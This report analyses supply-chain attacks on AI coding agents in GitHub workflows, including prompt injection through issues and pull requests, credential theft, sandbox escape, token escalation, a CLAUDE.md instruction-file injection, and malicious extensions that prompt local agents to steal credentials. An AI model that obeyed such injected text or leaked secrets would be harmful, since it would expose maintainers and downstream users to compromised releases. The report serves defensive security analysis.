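Model API keys appear in most of these demonstrations, but they are the least useful credential to someone who wants to alter a release. A key only identifies a customer to the company that runs the model, so it can't be used to change a repository or upload a package. A thief can still use it from any computer to run the model at the owner's expense until the owner cancels it. Microsoft advises projects to give each workflow its own key and to watch for use from unfamiliar addresses and sudden rises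 in traffic.

A repository token is more dangerous, but it expires when the job ends, which gave the attacker about five minutes in Lisichkin's scenario. The permissions the maintainer chose determine what the attacker can do in that time. The token in Daelman's test could alter issues and pull requests, which would allow vandalism and false approvals or labels, but Daelman does not list any permission to change code.

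The Gemini CLI triage workflow that Lisichkin studied in April also had a token that could not change code. But the token could start other workflows in the repository, and one of those had permission to write to the code. Pillar copied both workflows into its own GitHub organisation, used the weaker token to obtain the stronger one, and then changed the main branch. The researchers loosened the agent's instructions for this test to show what could follow an injection. The result is therefore good evidence about the permissions, but it doesn't show that the injection would have worked on Google's real Gemini CLI repository. Lisichkin advises planning for this kind of escalation because attackers usually use a different token from the one they steal.

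Trusted publishing relies on short-lived identity tokens. What a thief can do with one depends on which outside services accept it. A registry that accepts tokens only from the release workflow should reject one from the workflow that sorts issues, but a cloud account that accepts any workflow in the repository would give the thief whatever access the maintainer had granted. Lisichkin says identity tokens could be used to escalate an attack but does not report using the ones from google/draco, so nobody has shown publicly what they would have given access to.

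No researcher in these cases reports stealing a publication token. Guan points out that an agent may expose any secret that the maintainer has made available on its runner, including a publication token if the project keeps one there. Keeping the token elsewhere is sensible but may not be enough, since the intruder at Cline probably reached the npm token through the build cache.

### Copies, laboratories and live repositories

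| Agent | What the outsider controlled | Credential exposed | Where the test took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, issue sorting (December 2025) | Issue title and body | Model key, repository token | Private copy with test credentials |
| Claude Code Security Review (April 2026) | Pull request title | Model key, repository token | Guan's own test repository |
| Gemini CLI action (April 2026) | Issue title and comments | Model key | No outside project named |
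| GitHub Copilot (April 2026) | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, including a repository token | No outside project named |
| Gemini CLI on google/draco (April 2026) | Issue text | Model key, identity credentials | Google's live repository |
| Claude Code action (June 2026) | Text in an issue, pull request or comment | Model key | Microsoft's laboratory workflow |
| Claude Code (August 2026) | Issue text | GitHub and Anthropic credentials | Anthropic's own repository, according to press reports |

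The google/draco case is the only one in which the researchers themselves report secrets leaking from somebody else's live system. The Black Hat findings may also qualify. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, writes that Meged stole secrets from all three vendors' repositories, and Underhill also mentions code running on the vendors' machines. But Underhill's description of the Codex attack mentions only lasting control over the agent, not a stolen secret, so the reports don't quite agree on what Meged took from whom.

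A test on a faithful copy is still useful, because the copy has the same settings and permissions as the original. But it is easier than a real attack, because the researcher can try as often as necessary without a maintainer noticing a string of odd issues. None of these researchers says how many attempts failed. The only hint is Lisichkin's report that the model had refused five other researchers who asked it for secrets. It is unclear how many times an attacker would have to reword the request.

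Several of the firms behind this research sell protection against the problem. Daelman's report includes an advertisement for Aikido's scanner, Lisichkin's ends with one for a Pillar product that finds agents in CI/CD, and Microsoft has a large security business. This is a reason to be careful with their broad claims, such as the one about five unnamed companies. Their commercial interest matters less for the individual flaws, because Anthropic, Google and GitHub confirmed them, paid for the reports or changed their products, and had no commercial reason to exaggerate.

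The disclosures show that an outsider's text can extract credentials from widely used agents, including one that Google was running in public. They can't show how often this would work elsewhere, because researchers choose promising targets and publish what succeeds, and none of them counted the agentic workflows that would have withstood the same attack. There is also little evidence of criminal use. When Google published CVE-2026-12537 in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of it, although Microsoft's observations and the Cline incident show that strangers do attempt prompt injection on live projects.

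In its triage workflow for Gemini CLI, Google deliberately withheld the repository token from the agent's step, and a comment in the file explained that the step handled untrusted input. However, an earlier step in the same job had left a copy of the token on the runner, where the agent could read it. Pillar Security concluded from a later flaw in another Google repository that "new attack surfaces are not yet reflected in threat models". The Gemini CLI workflow suggests a more specific problem, because Google had considered a hostile issue but had not removed every copy of the token from the agent's reach.

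## Disclosures that reached AI companies' own release systems

Most of the researchers in these cases stopped once they held a credential. Two disclosures from 2026 trace an outsider's access from an issue to the systems AI companies use to release their own coding tools. In June, the researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security described a path to the source code of Anthropic's Claude Code action. In November, the security company Depi described a path to the npm package of OpenAI's Codex. Both companies have fixed the weaknesses, and there is no public evidence that anyone used either path to ship a malicious release.

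### A permission check that let in any app

The Claude Code action needs a lot of access. A project that adopts it installs Anthropic's GitHub App, a kind of bot account that can by default read and change the project's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. According to Anthropic's documentation, only users with write access to the repository could start the action, and Daelman had counted this default as a protection in December 2025.

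*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a gap in the protection. The action checked whether a human user had write access but accepted every GitHub App, presumably because administrators normally choose which apps to install. But anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue in a public repository where it isn't installed, so the action treated a stranger's app as a trusted user.

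The action has one mode for answering people who mention Claude and another for fixed tasks such as sorting issues. Only the first mode also checked that a human had started it, which would have stopped a stranger's app. According to a comment in Anthropic's code, this check is meant to prevent bots from triggering each other in loops, so it may have kept attackers out of the first mode by accident.

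This failure was an ordinary access control mistake that didn't involve a language model. It exposed projects that had kept the safe default and had good reason to think strangers couldn't reach their agent.

### How a workflow's identity became write access

Once the agent was reading an outsider's issue, RyotaK could make it run commands and copy what it found back into the issue. He notes that reliable injection took more careful wording than the example in his post. The most valuable data the agent exposed were the credentials a workflow uses to request an identity token from GitHub. Anthropic's service exchanges the identity token for a token for its GitHub App, and anyone holding the App token can change the repository's code and workflow files.

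RyotaK's tests show how valuable identity credentials like those from google/draco can be if an outside service exchanges them for broad access.

A maintainer who judged the agent by the permissions listed in the workflow file would probably have concluded that it could not change any code. Anthropic's default workflow gives the job permission to read code, issues and pull requests, and to request an identity token. The write access belongs to the app, so it doesn't appear in that list.

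Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository. Other projects fetch an action directly from its repository, not through a registry, so write access to the repository is almost equivalent to permission to publish. An attacker using this route would not have needed a poisoned cache or a publication token.

RyotaK's conclusion that every repository using the action would have been compromised is too broad, because projects that identified the action by its cryptographic hash would have kept running the old code. But projects that copied Anthropic's own examples, which refer to the action by a version tag, would have received the altered code as soon as the attacker moved the tag. RyotaK's tests also could not show whether Anthropic's real repository had other safeguards, such as a rule that someone must review each change.

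### A second route through Anthropic's example

RyotaK reported the faulty check on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 16 January. The next day he reported a second route that did not depend on the check.

Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. The documentation called this option a significant risk and reserved it for jobs with "extremely limited permissions", such as a labelling job that can write only to issues. RyotaK argues that even this recommended use was unsafe. The job still needed a key for Anthropic's model, and the action published a summary of its work on a public page, where an injected agent could leak secrets. Permission to write to issues also allowed the agent to edit issues that other people had opened.

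An attacker could use that last permission to get from the weak workflow to a stronger one. Anthropic's default workflow starts when someone with write access mentions Claude. The workflow checked who had started it but not whether somebody else had changed the text since. An outsider with a token from the sorting job could alter a trusted person's issue before the agent read it, and the agent would treat the outsider's text as a trusted request. The attacker could then gain write access the same way as before.

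This route is less reliable than the first because the attacker must wait for a trusted user to invoke Claude, then act quickly. It is harder to find by examining one workflow at a time, though. The sorting job cannot change code and strangers cannot start the default workflow, but the two are dangerous together because they work on the same issues.

### Anthropic's repairs and the 7.8 rating

The first fix took four days, but several rounds of new bypasses and repairs followed from February to April. Anthropic turned off the public summary by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow started. It also restricted a tool that could have sent data to an outside server, and removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent runs. This last measure appears to be the one in which Microsoft reported a gap in April.

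The Hacker News advises projects to update to version 1.0.94 of the action, which contains the fixes for RyotaK's reports. It also says any agent that strangers can start should have no secrets beyond the model key and the repository token, and no tools that could send data out. RyotaK recommends not opening the action to strangers even when its permissions are few. His experience supports this stricter advice, since by June he had reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let an attacker get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

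Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 under CVSS v4.0, the current version of the standard severity scale, and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses. The rating is hard to reconcile with the 9.4 that Anthropic gave Guan's attack on its security reviewer, because Guan's attack obtained a model key and a repository token, while RyotaK's could have reached code that other projects run. CVSS scores describe a flaw and its technical effects but don't count how many projects depend on the affected product, so neither rating is much help in judging how far an attack could have spread.

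John Stawinski, another security researcher, published a disclosure about the same action in February 2026. By then Anthropic had fixed the faulty check but was still working on the weaknesses in RyotaK's second report. RyotaK's post does not mention Stawinski, and we can't tell from the dates alone whether the two found the same flaw, so Stawinski's disclosure should not count as independent confirmation of RyotaK's.

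### A labelling agent that could only read

The agent at OpenAI had far fewer permissions than Anthropic's app. It read new issues in the Codex repository and suggested labels for them. A copy of the workflow file, OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, shows that the agent's job could read the repository's code but not change it, and that the agent's step received a key for OpenAI's models. Anyone could start the job by opening an issue. OpenAI had stopped the workflow from running in forks, but according to a comment in the file, this was because forks lacked the model key and would waste computing time, not for security.

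OpenAI gives its users more cautious advice in the security checklist of its *Codex GitHub Action*, which recommends trusted events or explicit approval "instead of allowing everyone to run Codex against your repository". Anthropic had similarly warned against an option that its own example used. Both companies knew about the risk. An agent that sorts strangers' issues is only useful if strangers can start it, and both companies seem to have decided that the risk was acceptable for a job with so few permissions.

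Depi sells software that looks for possible attack paths in popular projects, and it flagged a GitHub Actions workflow used by Codex. In *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, Worty and Madder (2026) report that customers took the warning for a false positive because they could not believe that Codex was vulnerable. A threat model limited to the agent would support dismissing the warning, since it would find little worse than wrong labels and a stolen model key. Worty and Madder, whose real names are Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse, then investigated how far an attacker could get.

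*Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian press report on the researchers' work, describes the attack. An issue containing injected instructions made the agent run commands inside its sandbox, which restricts the files, processes and network connections those commands can reach. The researchers then escaped the sandbox and gained access to the memory of the program that controls the runner. OpenAI had kept the job's GitHub tokens out of the agent's environment, but they were still in that program's memory, and the researchers extracted two. Google had made a similar mistake in its Gemini CLI workflow.

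With the stolen tokens, an attacker could prepare a poisoned cache for a build workflow that had more rights than the labelling job. The intruder at Cline probably did the same. The final stage required a maintainer to do a routine clean-up, which would have started a workflow that the attacker had prepared. That workflow might have obtained the proof of identity that npm accepts under trusted publishing, which would have let the attacker publish a version of Codex. Trusted publishing would not have blocked this path, and it does not protect against an attacker who takes over Cline's nightly workflow either.

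### OpenAI's repair

Depi reported its findings through Bugcrowd, a bug bounty service. OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands. This fix was in place by 15 November, when Antipov described it, but he does not say when it was made. OpenAI had paid an initial reward of $1,000 and was still considering the final assessment. The attack path had no CVE entry or severity score, and Codex users did not need to update anything.

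The replacement suits the task because a model can choose a label by reading the issue and returning a few words. The agent's ability to run commands was unnecessary and added risk. A stranger may still trick the new model into choosing the wrong label, but the model cannot run code on the runner. Anthropic could not fix its action the same way, because customers also use it to write code.

The Codex repository had another weak agent workflow besides the labelling job. The AGENTS.md problem that Novee Security presented in August affected a workflow that looks for duplicate issues, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*.

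### How much the researchers tested

RyotaK states in a footnote that he compromised none of Anthropic's repositories and validated all his findings in his own test repositories. His tests went as far as exploiting the vulnerability to make a commit, a saved change to a repository's code. They probably also involved one part of Anthropic's real infrastructure, since the action gets its write token from Anthropic's service. He did not test the effect on the action's real repository or on the projects that use it.

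The evidence for Depi's path is weaker. Worty and Madder write that the vulnerability let them "gain control over the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official npm package". They later call it a "potential path" to compromising the package, which fits the evidence better. According to Antipov, they demonstrated the commands and the token theft in their own test environment but did not confirm that they could release a malicious version.

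| Step | Claude Code action (RyotaK) | Codex (Worty and Madder) |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue makes the agent run commands | Done in test repositories | Done in a test environment |
| The attacker obtains credentials | Done in test repositories | Done in a test environment, with a looser sandbox than OpenAI's |
| The attacker reaches a more privileged workflow | Not needed on the first route; done in test repositories on the second | Described, but not among the steps that Antipov lists as demonstrated |
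| The attacker gains authority over the release | Write access gained in test repositories | Argued |
| Users receive altered software | Argued | Argued |

Neither RyotaK nor Depi is reported to have carried out any of these steps on the real repositories, but Novee worked on those repositories, according to Underhill.

The sandbox is one of two technical gaps in Depi's case. OpenAI's public workflow used a setting that let the agent only read files, but the researchers tested their escape under one that also let it write to its working folder. The same escape may work under both, but Antipov considers the whole path unproven in OpenAI's original configuration. An attacker who could not leave the sandbox would not have reached the tokens needed for the later steps.

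The other gap is whether the build cache step would have worked on OpenAI's repository. The read-only default that GitHub introduced on 26 June 2026 covers runs started by a new issue, and stealing a read-only token would not let an attacker write to the cache. Worty and Madder say they began working together six months before they published and that this was their first operation together, so they probably started it around May. If they worked out the cache step before 26 June, it may well have been possible at that time. After that date, it would have depended on the permissions OpenAI had given the workflow.

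Depi's path is therefore best treated as a plausible attack of which only the beginning was tested, while RyotaK's attack worked on copies of the real setup. OpenAI removed the agent from the workflow, which suggests that it took the report seriously but doesn't show that it accepted every step. The initial reward of $1,000 would be small for proven control over the Codex package.

The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used the path through Anthropic's action against a live target, and Antipov found no confirmation that anyone had infected the official Codex package. An attack on either project would have begun with an issue on a public repository, and Bargury's work on Cline showed that archives can preserve such issues after deletion. The lack of reports is therefore mildly reassuring if someone has searched for such issues. However, RyotaK warns that attackers had exploited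 variants of the second weakness before he published, and the example in his timeline is Cline.

### When the compromised project is a tool that others run

The Claude Code action and Codex are unusual targets because other projects run them automatically. Thousands of projects use Anthropic's action, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. An altered action would run in those projects' automation the next time an event triggered it, with access to any secrets the job held.

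The attack on tj-actions had already spread this way in 2025. A compromise of Anthropic's action could do more harm to each project it reached, because the action gets write access to the code by default. Projects that follow a tag or a branch would receive the change automatically, and AI companies use such references too. The old Codex labelling workflow fetched OpenAI's action from its main branch, so it would have run the newest code there.

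A malicious Codex package would spread differently, through installations and updates on developers' computers as well as through automated builds. Codex is a tool for running commands and editing files, so an altered version would start with access that other malicious software might first have to gain. Worty and Madder put the package's downloads at millions a month. Even two million a month would mean about 22,000 downloads in an average eight hours, which is how long Cline's unauthorised version remained current. That version was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. For both packages, download counts overstate the number of people affected.

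Both companies also used their coding agents to maintain the repositories from which they release those agents, so a flaw in an agent could become a flaw in its own release process. The faulty permission check in Anthropic's action exposed the repository that contained the check, and escaping the Codex sandbox was the second step in reaching the Codex package. Most software does not have this problem. A bug in an image-processing library, for example, rarely lets strangers alter the library's next version.

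A project that uses these tools remains exposed even if it closes its own agent to outsiders. If someone had taken over Anthropic's repository through an issue there, the project could have run altered code even if its maintainers let only trusted colleagues start the Claude Code action. A whole-path threat model that started with the project's own issues and pull requests would miss this, because the first untrusted input would have arrived in Anthropic's repository.

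## Comparable attacks in which no agent was successfully manipulated

The attack paths into Cline, the Claude Code action and Codex began with an agent, but their later steps mostly relied on older weaknesses in the surrounding automation. Attackers had been exploiting those weaknesses without agents, and in 2026 several of them reached users' machines. In one campaign, the attacker tried both ordinary workflow flaws and a prompt injection within the same few days, which makes it especially useful for comparison.

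### The hackerbot-claw campaign

On 20 February 2026, somebody created a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw. Its profile described an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and included a request for cryptocurrency donations. In *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis published by StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) lists seven repositories that the account had attacked by 2 March and five techniques that it used.

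Only one of the five techniques was prompt injection. In three projects, a workflow fetched code from the attacker's pull request and ran part of it with the repository's permissions. In three others, a workflow ran a command that included a branch name or file name the attacker had chosen. At two of the seven projects, Akri and Datadog's scanner, anyone on GitHub could start the vulnerable workflow by posting a comment.

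| Target | What the attacker controlled | Evidence that the attacker's code ran |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | A script in the pull request | Confirmed; a token with write access left the runner |
| Akri | A script in the pull request | Confirmed by the workflow's log |
| Trivy | A workflow component in the pull request | Confirmed; the attacker stole a token and used it |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | A branch name | An unexplained pause of over two minutes in the log |
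| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | A file name | A similar pause, but Datadog says the attack failed |
| RustPython | A branch name | The injected command started, then failed on an encoding error |
| ambient-code's platform | The instruction file of an AI reviewer | None; the agent refused |

Sharma's article gives three totals for the projects where the attacker's code ran: at least four, five, and at least six. The clear cases are awesome-go, Akri and Trivy. RustPython is a fourth if a command that started and then failed counts. Sharma rates execution at Microsoft and Datadog as likely, but *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen's (2026) analysis for Pillar Security, calls the Microsoft case unconfirmed. Datadog Security Labs writes that existing detections and preventive controls stopped the attack on its repository from succeeding, which could be true even if some of the attacker's code ran. A fair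 range is therefore three to six projects.

The attack on awesome-go, a popular list of Go software, took six pull requests over about 18 hours. Sharma thinks the first four failed for technical reasons, while Cohen interprets them as tests of which workflows would respond. The fifth ran the attacker's code. Eleven minutes later, the sixth did too, and also sent out the repository's token, which allowed its holder to change the repository's files and merge pull requests. Nobody has established whether the attacker used the token before it expired.

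Sources also disagree about whether a human or an autonomous agent ran the attacks. Robinson (2026), in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, an advisory for the Open Source Security Foundation, calls the campaign autonomous, as Sharma does. Cohen calls autonomous operation highly likely in the summary, but in the detailed analysis attributes the attacks to "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer". The speed of the attacks suggests heavy automation. The account once copied a repository and pushed a prepared change to the copy eleven seconds later. But someone started 10 of the 69 runs of the account's own workflow by hand, in four sessions that looked like a person's working hours. Shortly after the attack on Trivy succeeded, the account began updating its public profile less often, which Cohen interprets as a human decision to attract less attention.

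Cohen's second verdict fits this evidence better. In either case, the attacker was the one using the AI. The workflows at awesome-go, Akri and Trivy would have run the same pull requests if a person had written them by hand.

### How one pull request took over Trivy

Trivy, a widely used program from Aqua Security, scans software for known vulnerabilities. One of its workflows ran on `pull_request_target` and had access to secrets. The workflow file included a comment that the workflow never executed code from the pull request. According to Cohen, this was wrong because one step used a component stored in the repository, and the workflow loaded the pull request's copy of it.

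The job also held a personal access token that worked across Aqua's GitHub organisation and was much more powerful than the temporary token each job receives. On 28 February, the attacker's code ran on the runner and stole this token. Nineteen minutes later, the attacker used it to push a change to Trivy's repository without a pull request.

The attacker then made the repository private, put an empty one in its place and deleted Trivy's published releases. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases. Sharma, relying on Aqua's disclosure, says that all releases between versions 0.27.0 and 0.69.1 were deleted. The organisation-wide token also gave the attacker access to Aqua's publication tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, and the attacker published an altered Trivy extension on OpenVSX. Cohen says the whole sequence took under 45 minutes.

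This path was shorter than the one at Cline. The attacker did not need to poison a cache, because the workflow that strangers could start already held a credential that led to publication. The agent-only threat model does not cover this case, since the workflow contained no agent, but a threat model that tracked the token would have revealed the danger.

### The failed attempt on an AI reviewer

About ninety minutes after taking over Trivy, the attacker targeted ambient-code, a project that used Claude Code to review pull requests. The attacker used configuration-file injection, submitting a pull request that replaced CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads as the project's own instructions. The new instructions were to alter the project's front page, commit the change and post a comment approving the pull request.

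The project's workflow left the agent open to this attack. It ran on `pull_request_target`, loaded the attacker's copy of the instruction file and let any GitHub user start the review. The job also had permission to change code, against Anthropic's advice. But the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the instructions as an attack and posted a warning. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with a version that looked like ordinary review guidelines, which Claude also refused to follow.

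Sharma points out that the project had also restricted the agent to a few commands for reading and commenting on pull requests and listing issues. Even if the agent had obeyed the injected instructions, it could not have changed the front page or committed anything. It could still have posted a comment, so these limits would probably not have stopped the false approval. The harm from that comment would have depended on whether a maintainer believed it.

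Sharma calls Claude's refusal the only defence that held in the campaign, but this is hard to reconcile with Datadog's account of its own controls. Two refusals in one repository are also a small sample. They do show that the agent was a harder target here than the ordinary workflows, at least for this attacker, who asked for conspicuous vandalism and didn't persist. Experiments on live build systems give a better idea of how often models resist.

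### Trivy's second compromise

On 1 March, Aqua disclosed the attack and replaced its credentials. Two days later, Cohen listed Trivy as "fully remediated". On 19 March, somebody used Aqua's credentials to publish malicious software under Trivy's name.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) links the second attack to the first. The replacement of credentials in March "was not fully comprehensive", and the attacker kept access through ones that were still valid. Wiz, a cloud security company, also attributes the second attack to credentials that Aqua had not replaced after the first.

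The project's security advisory is less definite about how this worked. According to the text reproduced by Mondoo, Aqua revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once, so the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal new secrets as Aqua created them. Either way, the second compromise depended on a credential that remained valid after Aqua had discovered the first. Cline had similarly left its npm token active a few weeks earlier, though for a different reason.

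The second attack was far more harmful to users than the first. Aqua maintains two GitHub actions that let other projects run or install Trivy in their workflows. The attacker moved 76 of the 77 version tags of one action, and all seven of the other, to malicious code. Projects that referred to either action by an affected tag then ran the malicious code automatically, as in the tj-actions attack. The attacker also used Aqua's release automation to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4.

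The altered action searched the runner for passwords, cloud credentials and keys, then ran the normal scan, so the workflow appeared to have worked. Aqua writes that it contained the attack within about three hours, but according to its own list of exposure times, one of the actions remained dangerous until the next morning, roughly twelve hours after the attack began.

Aqua's post gives two possible reasons why one tag wasn't moved. A GitHub feature for immutable releases may have protected it, which is also the reason given in the copy of the advisory at GCVE, a vulnerability database. Or the attacker may have left it alone because it already pointed to the code they were using as a base, and moving it would have risked drawing attention. Only the first explanation would be evidence that the protection worked. Either way, projects that identified the action by a safe version's cryptographic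 hash were unaffected.

On 22 March, the attacker returned again, published two more malicious versions as Docker images (packaged copies of a program) and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. According to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026), anyone who pulled the affected images between 19 and 23 March may have had credentials stolen. Aqua says its commercial products were not affected because it builds them on separate systems, with separate secrets, and reviews code from the open-source version before adopting it.

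Malicious code used in the March attack contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for stealing cloud credentials. Aqua considers this attribution plausible but notes that the label could be false. In its timeline, Aqua attributes the February and March attacks to one threat actor, although the jokes that hackerbot-claw left in Trivy's repository look very different from the careful credential theft that followed. Someone else may have obtained the stolen access between the two attacks, but no public evidence shows whether this happened.

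### Credentials stolen from Trivy's users

Trivy's users were often software projects whose automation held credentials for publishing other packages. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of its projects used the compromised action. Aqua warned users to treat any npm publishing token on an affected runner as stolen, because attackers were already using such tokens to spread malware through npm.

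Reports have linked the compromise of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, to the attack on Trivy. Aqua's statements establish only that credentials it had failed to cancel made the March attack possible and that the altered Trivy collected secrets from other projects' runners. Aqua's investigation did not set out to determine whether LiteLLM's publication token was among those secrets, which would require evidence from LiteLLM's systems. If it was, Aqua's credentials were an early cause of the LiteLLM compromise, but the stolen token was not Aqua's.

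Trend Micro attributes a similar sequence in April to the same group. Attackers altered several distribution channels of Checkmarx's KICS scanner, then used stolen npm tokens to hijack the command-line program of the password manager Bitwarden. According to Google Cloud, TeamPCP got into its targets in various ways between February and May, including through `pull_request_target`. The group sold the stolen data or worked with extortion groups. There is much less evidence of criminals making money from prompt injection against build systems.

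### Other attacks through ordinary flaws

The closest comparison with Cline is another of Khan's disclosures, a weakness reported in December 2025 that could have let an attacker compromise Angular, Google's framework for building web applications. *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes the entry point as a "textbook" injection into a workflow in a neighbouring, unimportant repository. Running code there had no impact by itself, but an attacker could have used cache poisoning and several further steps to reach Angular's main repository. The path resembles Cline's from the poisoned cache onward, but it began without an agent. Google fixed the problem, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

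According to Trend Micro, on 24 April 2026 someone used script injection in a GitHub Actions workflow to start the release process of elementary-data, a Python package. The project's own automation then built, signed and published a malicious version. In the Codex case, Worty and Madder could only argue that such an outcome was possible.

In July, an attacker published malicious versions of four npm packages from the AsyncAPI project that together had over three million weekly downloads. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably used a flaw in the project's CI/CD to steal the credentials of its release bot. As in the Cline attack, the flaw had been publicly disclosed before the malicious release.

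An attacker doesn't always need the authority to publish a package. In May 2026, a campaign known as Megalodon added malicious code to more than 5,000 GitHub repositories, including that of Tiledesk, a customer service platform. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* quotes SafeDep's finding that the attacker never touched Tiledesk's npm account. A maintainer published seven versions from the altered source without noticing the change. Restricting who may hold a publication token would not have prevented this, because an authorised person made the release.

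Some attackers try many repositories instead of studying one. *Inside a GitHub Supply Chain Attack Campaign*, published by the security company Radware on 29 October 2026, describes an attacker who targeted public repositories through issues, pull requests and comments. An outsider would put a prompt injection in the same places, but this attacker tried to inject commands into ordinary workflows. Radware found attempts to extract data from CI/CD and evidence that some of the attacker's code had run.

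TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers in a larger campaign in November used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Their malicious code ran in at least 1,835 of them, or about 3%. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the code collected cloud credentials and secrets from CI/CD. The 3% gives a rough idea of the campaign's success rate, but it doesn't estimate how many projects a complete stranger could attack, since some of the stolen accounts may have had rights in the repositories they targeted.

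These cases support the conclusion that manipulating an agent is only one of several ways to get code running on a runner. Once the code is running, the tokens, caches and release rules determine what happens next. Trivy's vulnerable workflow in February had no agent, so removing agents from the project would not have helped. Fixing the token would have helped regardless of how the attacker got in.

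A project that has removed every unsafe command and every unsafe use of `pull_request_target` can still be vulnerable if an agent with command-line access reads its issues, as Cline's did. The comparison also can't show which kind of entry succeeds more often, because researchers and reporters mostly learn about attacks that worked or were noticed, and far more projects have ordinary workflows than agentic ones.

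### When compromised software instructs the agent

In several attacks, the attacker first compromised a package, extension or repository by means other than prompt injection, then used the altered software to try to direct AI agents on users' machines.

An early case involved Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. In July 2025, someone used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add a prompt to the source code of its VS Code extension, and Amazon released the altered version. The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that the added code did not run because it contained an error.

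The following month, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects. They had obtained its npm token through conventional command injection, using a workflow that pasted the title of a pull request into a command. Where AI command-line tools were installed, the malicious versions tried to use them to search for files that might contain secrets.

The Trivy extension that the attacker published in February 2026 did the same thing more elaborately. Cohen found that when a developer opened a project, the extension tried to start five different AI coding agents in the background with their permission checks turned off. It gave each one a prompt of about 2,000 words that posed as a legal investigation. The prompt instructed the agent to gather credentials and send them through any channel it could find, such as email or chat. A later version instead instructed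 the agent to upload its findings to a new repository in the developer's GitHub account.

Cohen describes this as turning developers' assistants into "credential-stealing accomplices", but does not identify any victim. No public repository with the name given in the second prompt had been found by 3 March. It is unclear whether anyone installed that version, or whether the agents would have followed the prompts.

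The attacker gained access without the agent. An extension that can start other programs can usually also read a developer's files, so this one could have searched for credentials itself. Using an agent saved the attacker from writing the search in ordinary code. It may also have made the theft harder to spot, since an upload to the developer's own GitHub account looks like normal work.

A newer variant works without anyone installing a package. According to StepSecurity, in an attack on 5 June 2026, a malicious commit planted files that took effect when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. Some of the planted files used a feature that runs a command whenever a session starts, so the language model could not refuse. Others contained written instructions for the agent, and only those files depended on prompt injection.

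## What signatures and provenance records show after a build is compromised

Cline 2.3.0, which somebody published using an exposed token, had no provenance attestation, and StepSecurity treated that as a warning sign. Less than three months later, on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build systems, these packages had valid attestations with the correct repository and workflow, so checking whether an attestation existed would not have flagged them.

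A signature identifies who or what released a package, but it doesn't show that the build wasn't tampered with. How much a user can conclude from the signature depends on the kind of authority behind the release.

### What each form of authority proves

An upload with a publication token proves only that somebody had the token. npm's older "classic" tokens also gave broad access to the owner's account, and GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) cites this as a reason for withdrawing them. Their replacements can have narrower permissions, and new tokens that can publish last at most 90 days, according to the OpenJS Foundation.

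With trusted publishing, a maintainer registers a repository and the name of a workflow file with npm. Each time the workflow runs, GitHub can issue it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that lasts minutes. A successful upload therefore shows that the request used that workflow's identity. The TanStack attackers extracted an identity token and used it while it was still valid, although npm's documentation states that trusted publishing's short-lived credentials "cannot be extracted or reused".

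As the Cline incident showed, npm's trusted publishing doesn't block ordinary tokens unless the maintainer disallows them in a separate setting. The current documentation states this, but GitHub (2025) wrote at launch that npm would "only accept publishes from the specific workflow you've authorized".

A signing key or certificate works independently of the registry. The developer signs the finished program, and the user's computer can check the signature before running it. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since someone with the key signed it. If malicious code entered the program before signing, the signature covers it too.

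A provenance attestation records the source, the workflow, and the branch or tag from which the workflow ran. npm creates the attestation automatically when a project uses trusted publishing from a public repository on GitHub or GitLab. The build system fills in the details from what it observes, so they can be accurate even if an attacker's code was running inside the build. The details don't show whether a file restored from the build cache was the one the maintainers saved there.

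### Two malicious releases of one package

Suppose the small JavaScript library described at the beginning normally uses trusted publishing, with an attestation, and signs its releases with its own key. Its maintainers have left token publishing enabled.

In one attack, a thief steals an npm publication token and uploads an altered version of a library from another computer. npm accepts the token, but the package lacks the usual provenance attestation because the library's release workflow never ran. It also lacks the project's signature unless the thief has the signing key.

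In another attack, the source code is clean and the real release workflow runs, but it restores altered files from a poisoned cache. The workflow then builds the package and publishes it with a valid signature from the project's key and a valid attestation.

| Check | Would it notice the upload with a stolen token? | Would it notice the release built from altered files? |
|---|---|---|
| npm checks the publisher's credential | No | No |
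| A user checks the project's own signature | Yes, unless the thief has the key | No |
| A user checks that an attestation exists | Yes, because earlier releases had one | No |
| A user compares the repository, workflow and branch with the expected ones | Yes, because the expected details are missing | No |
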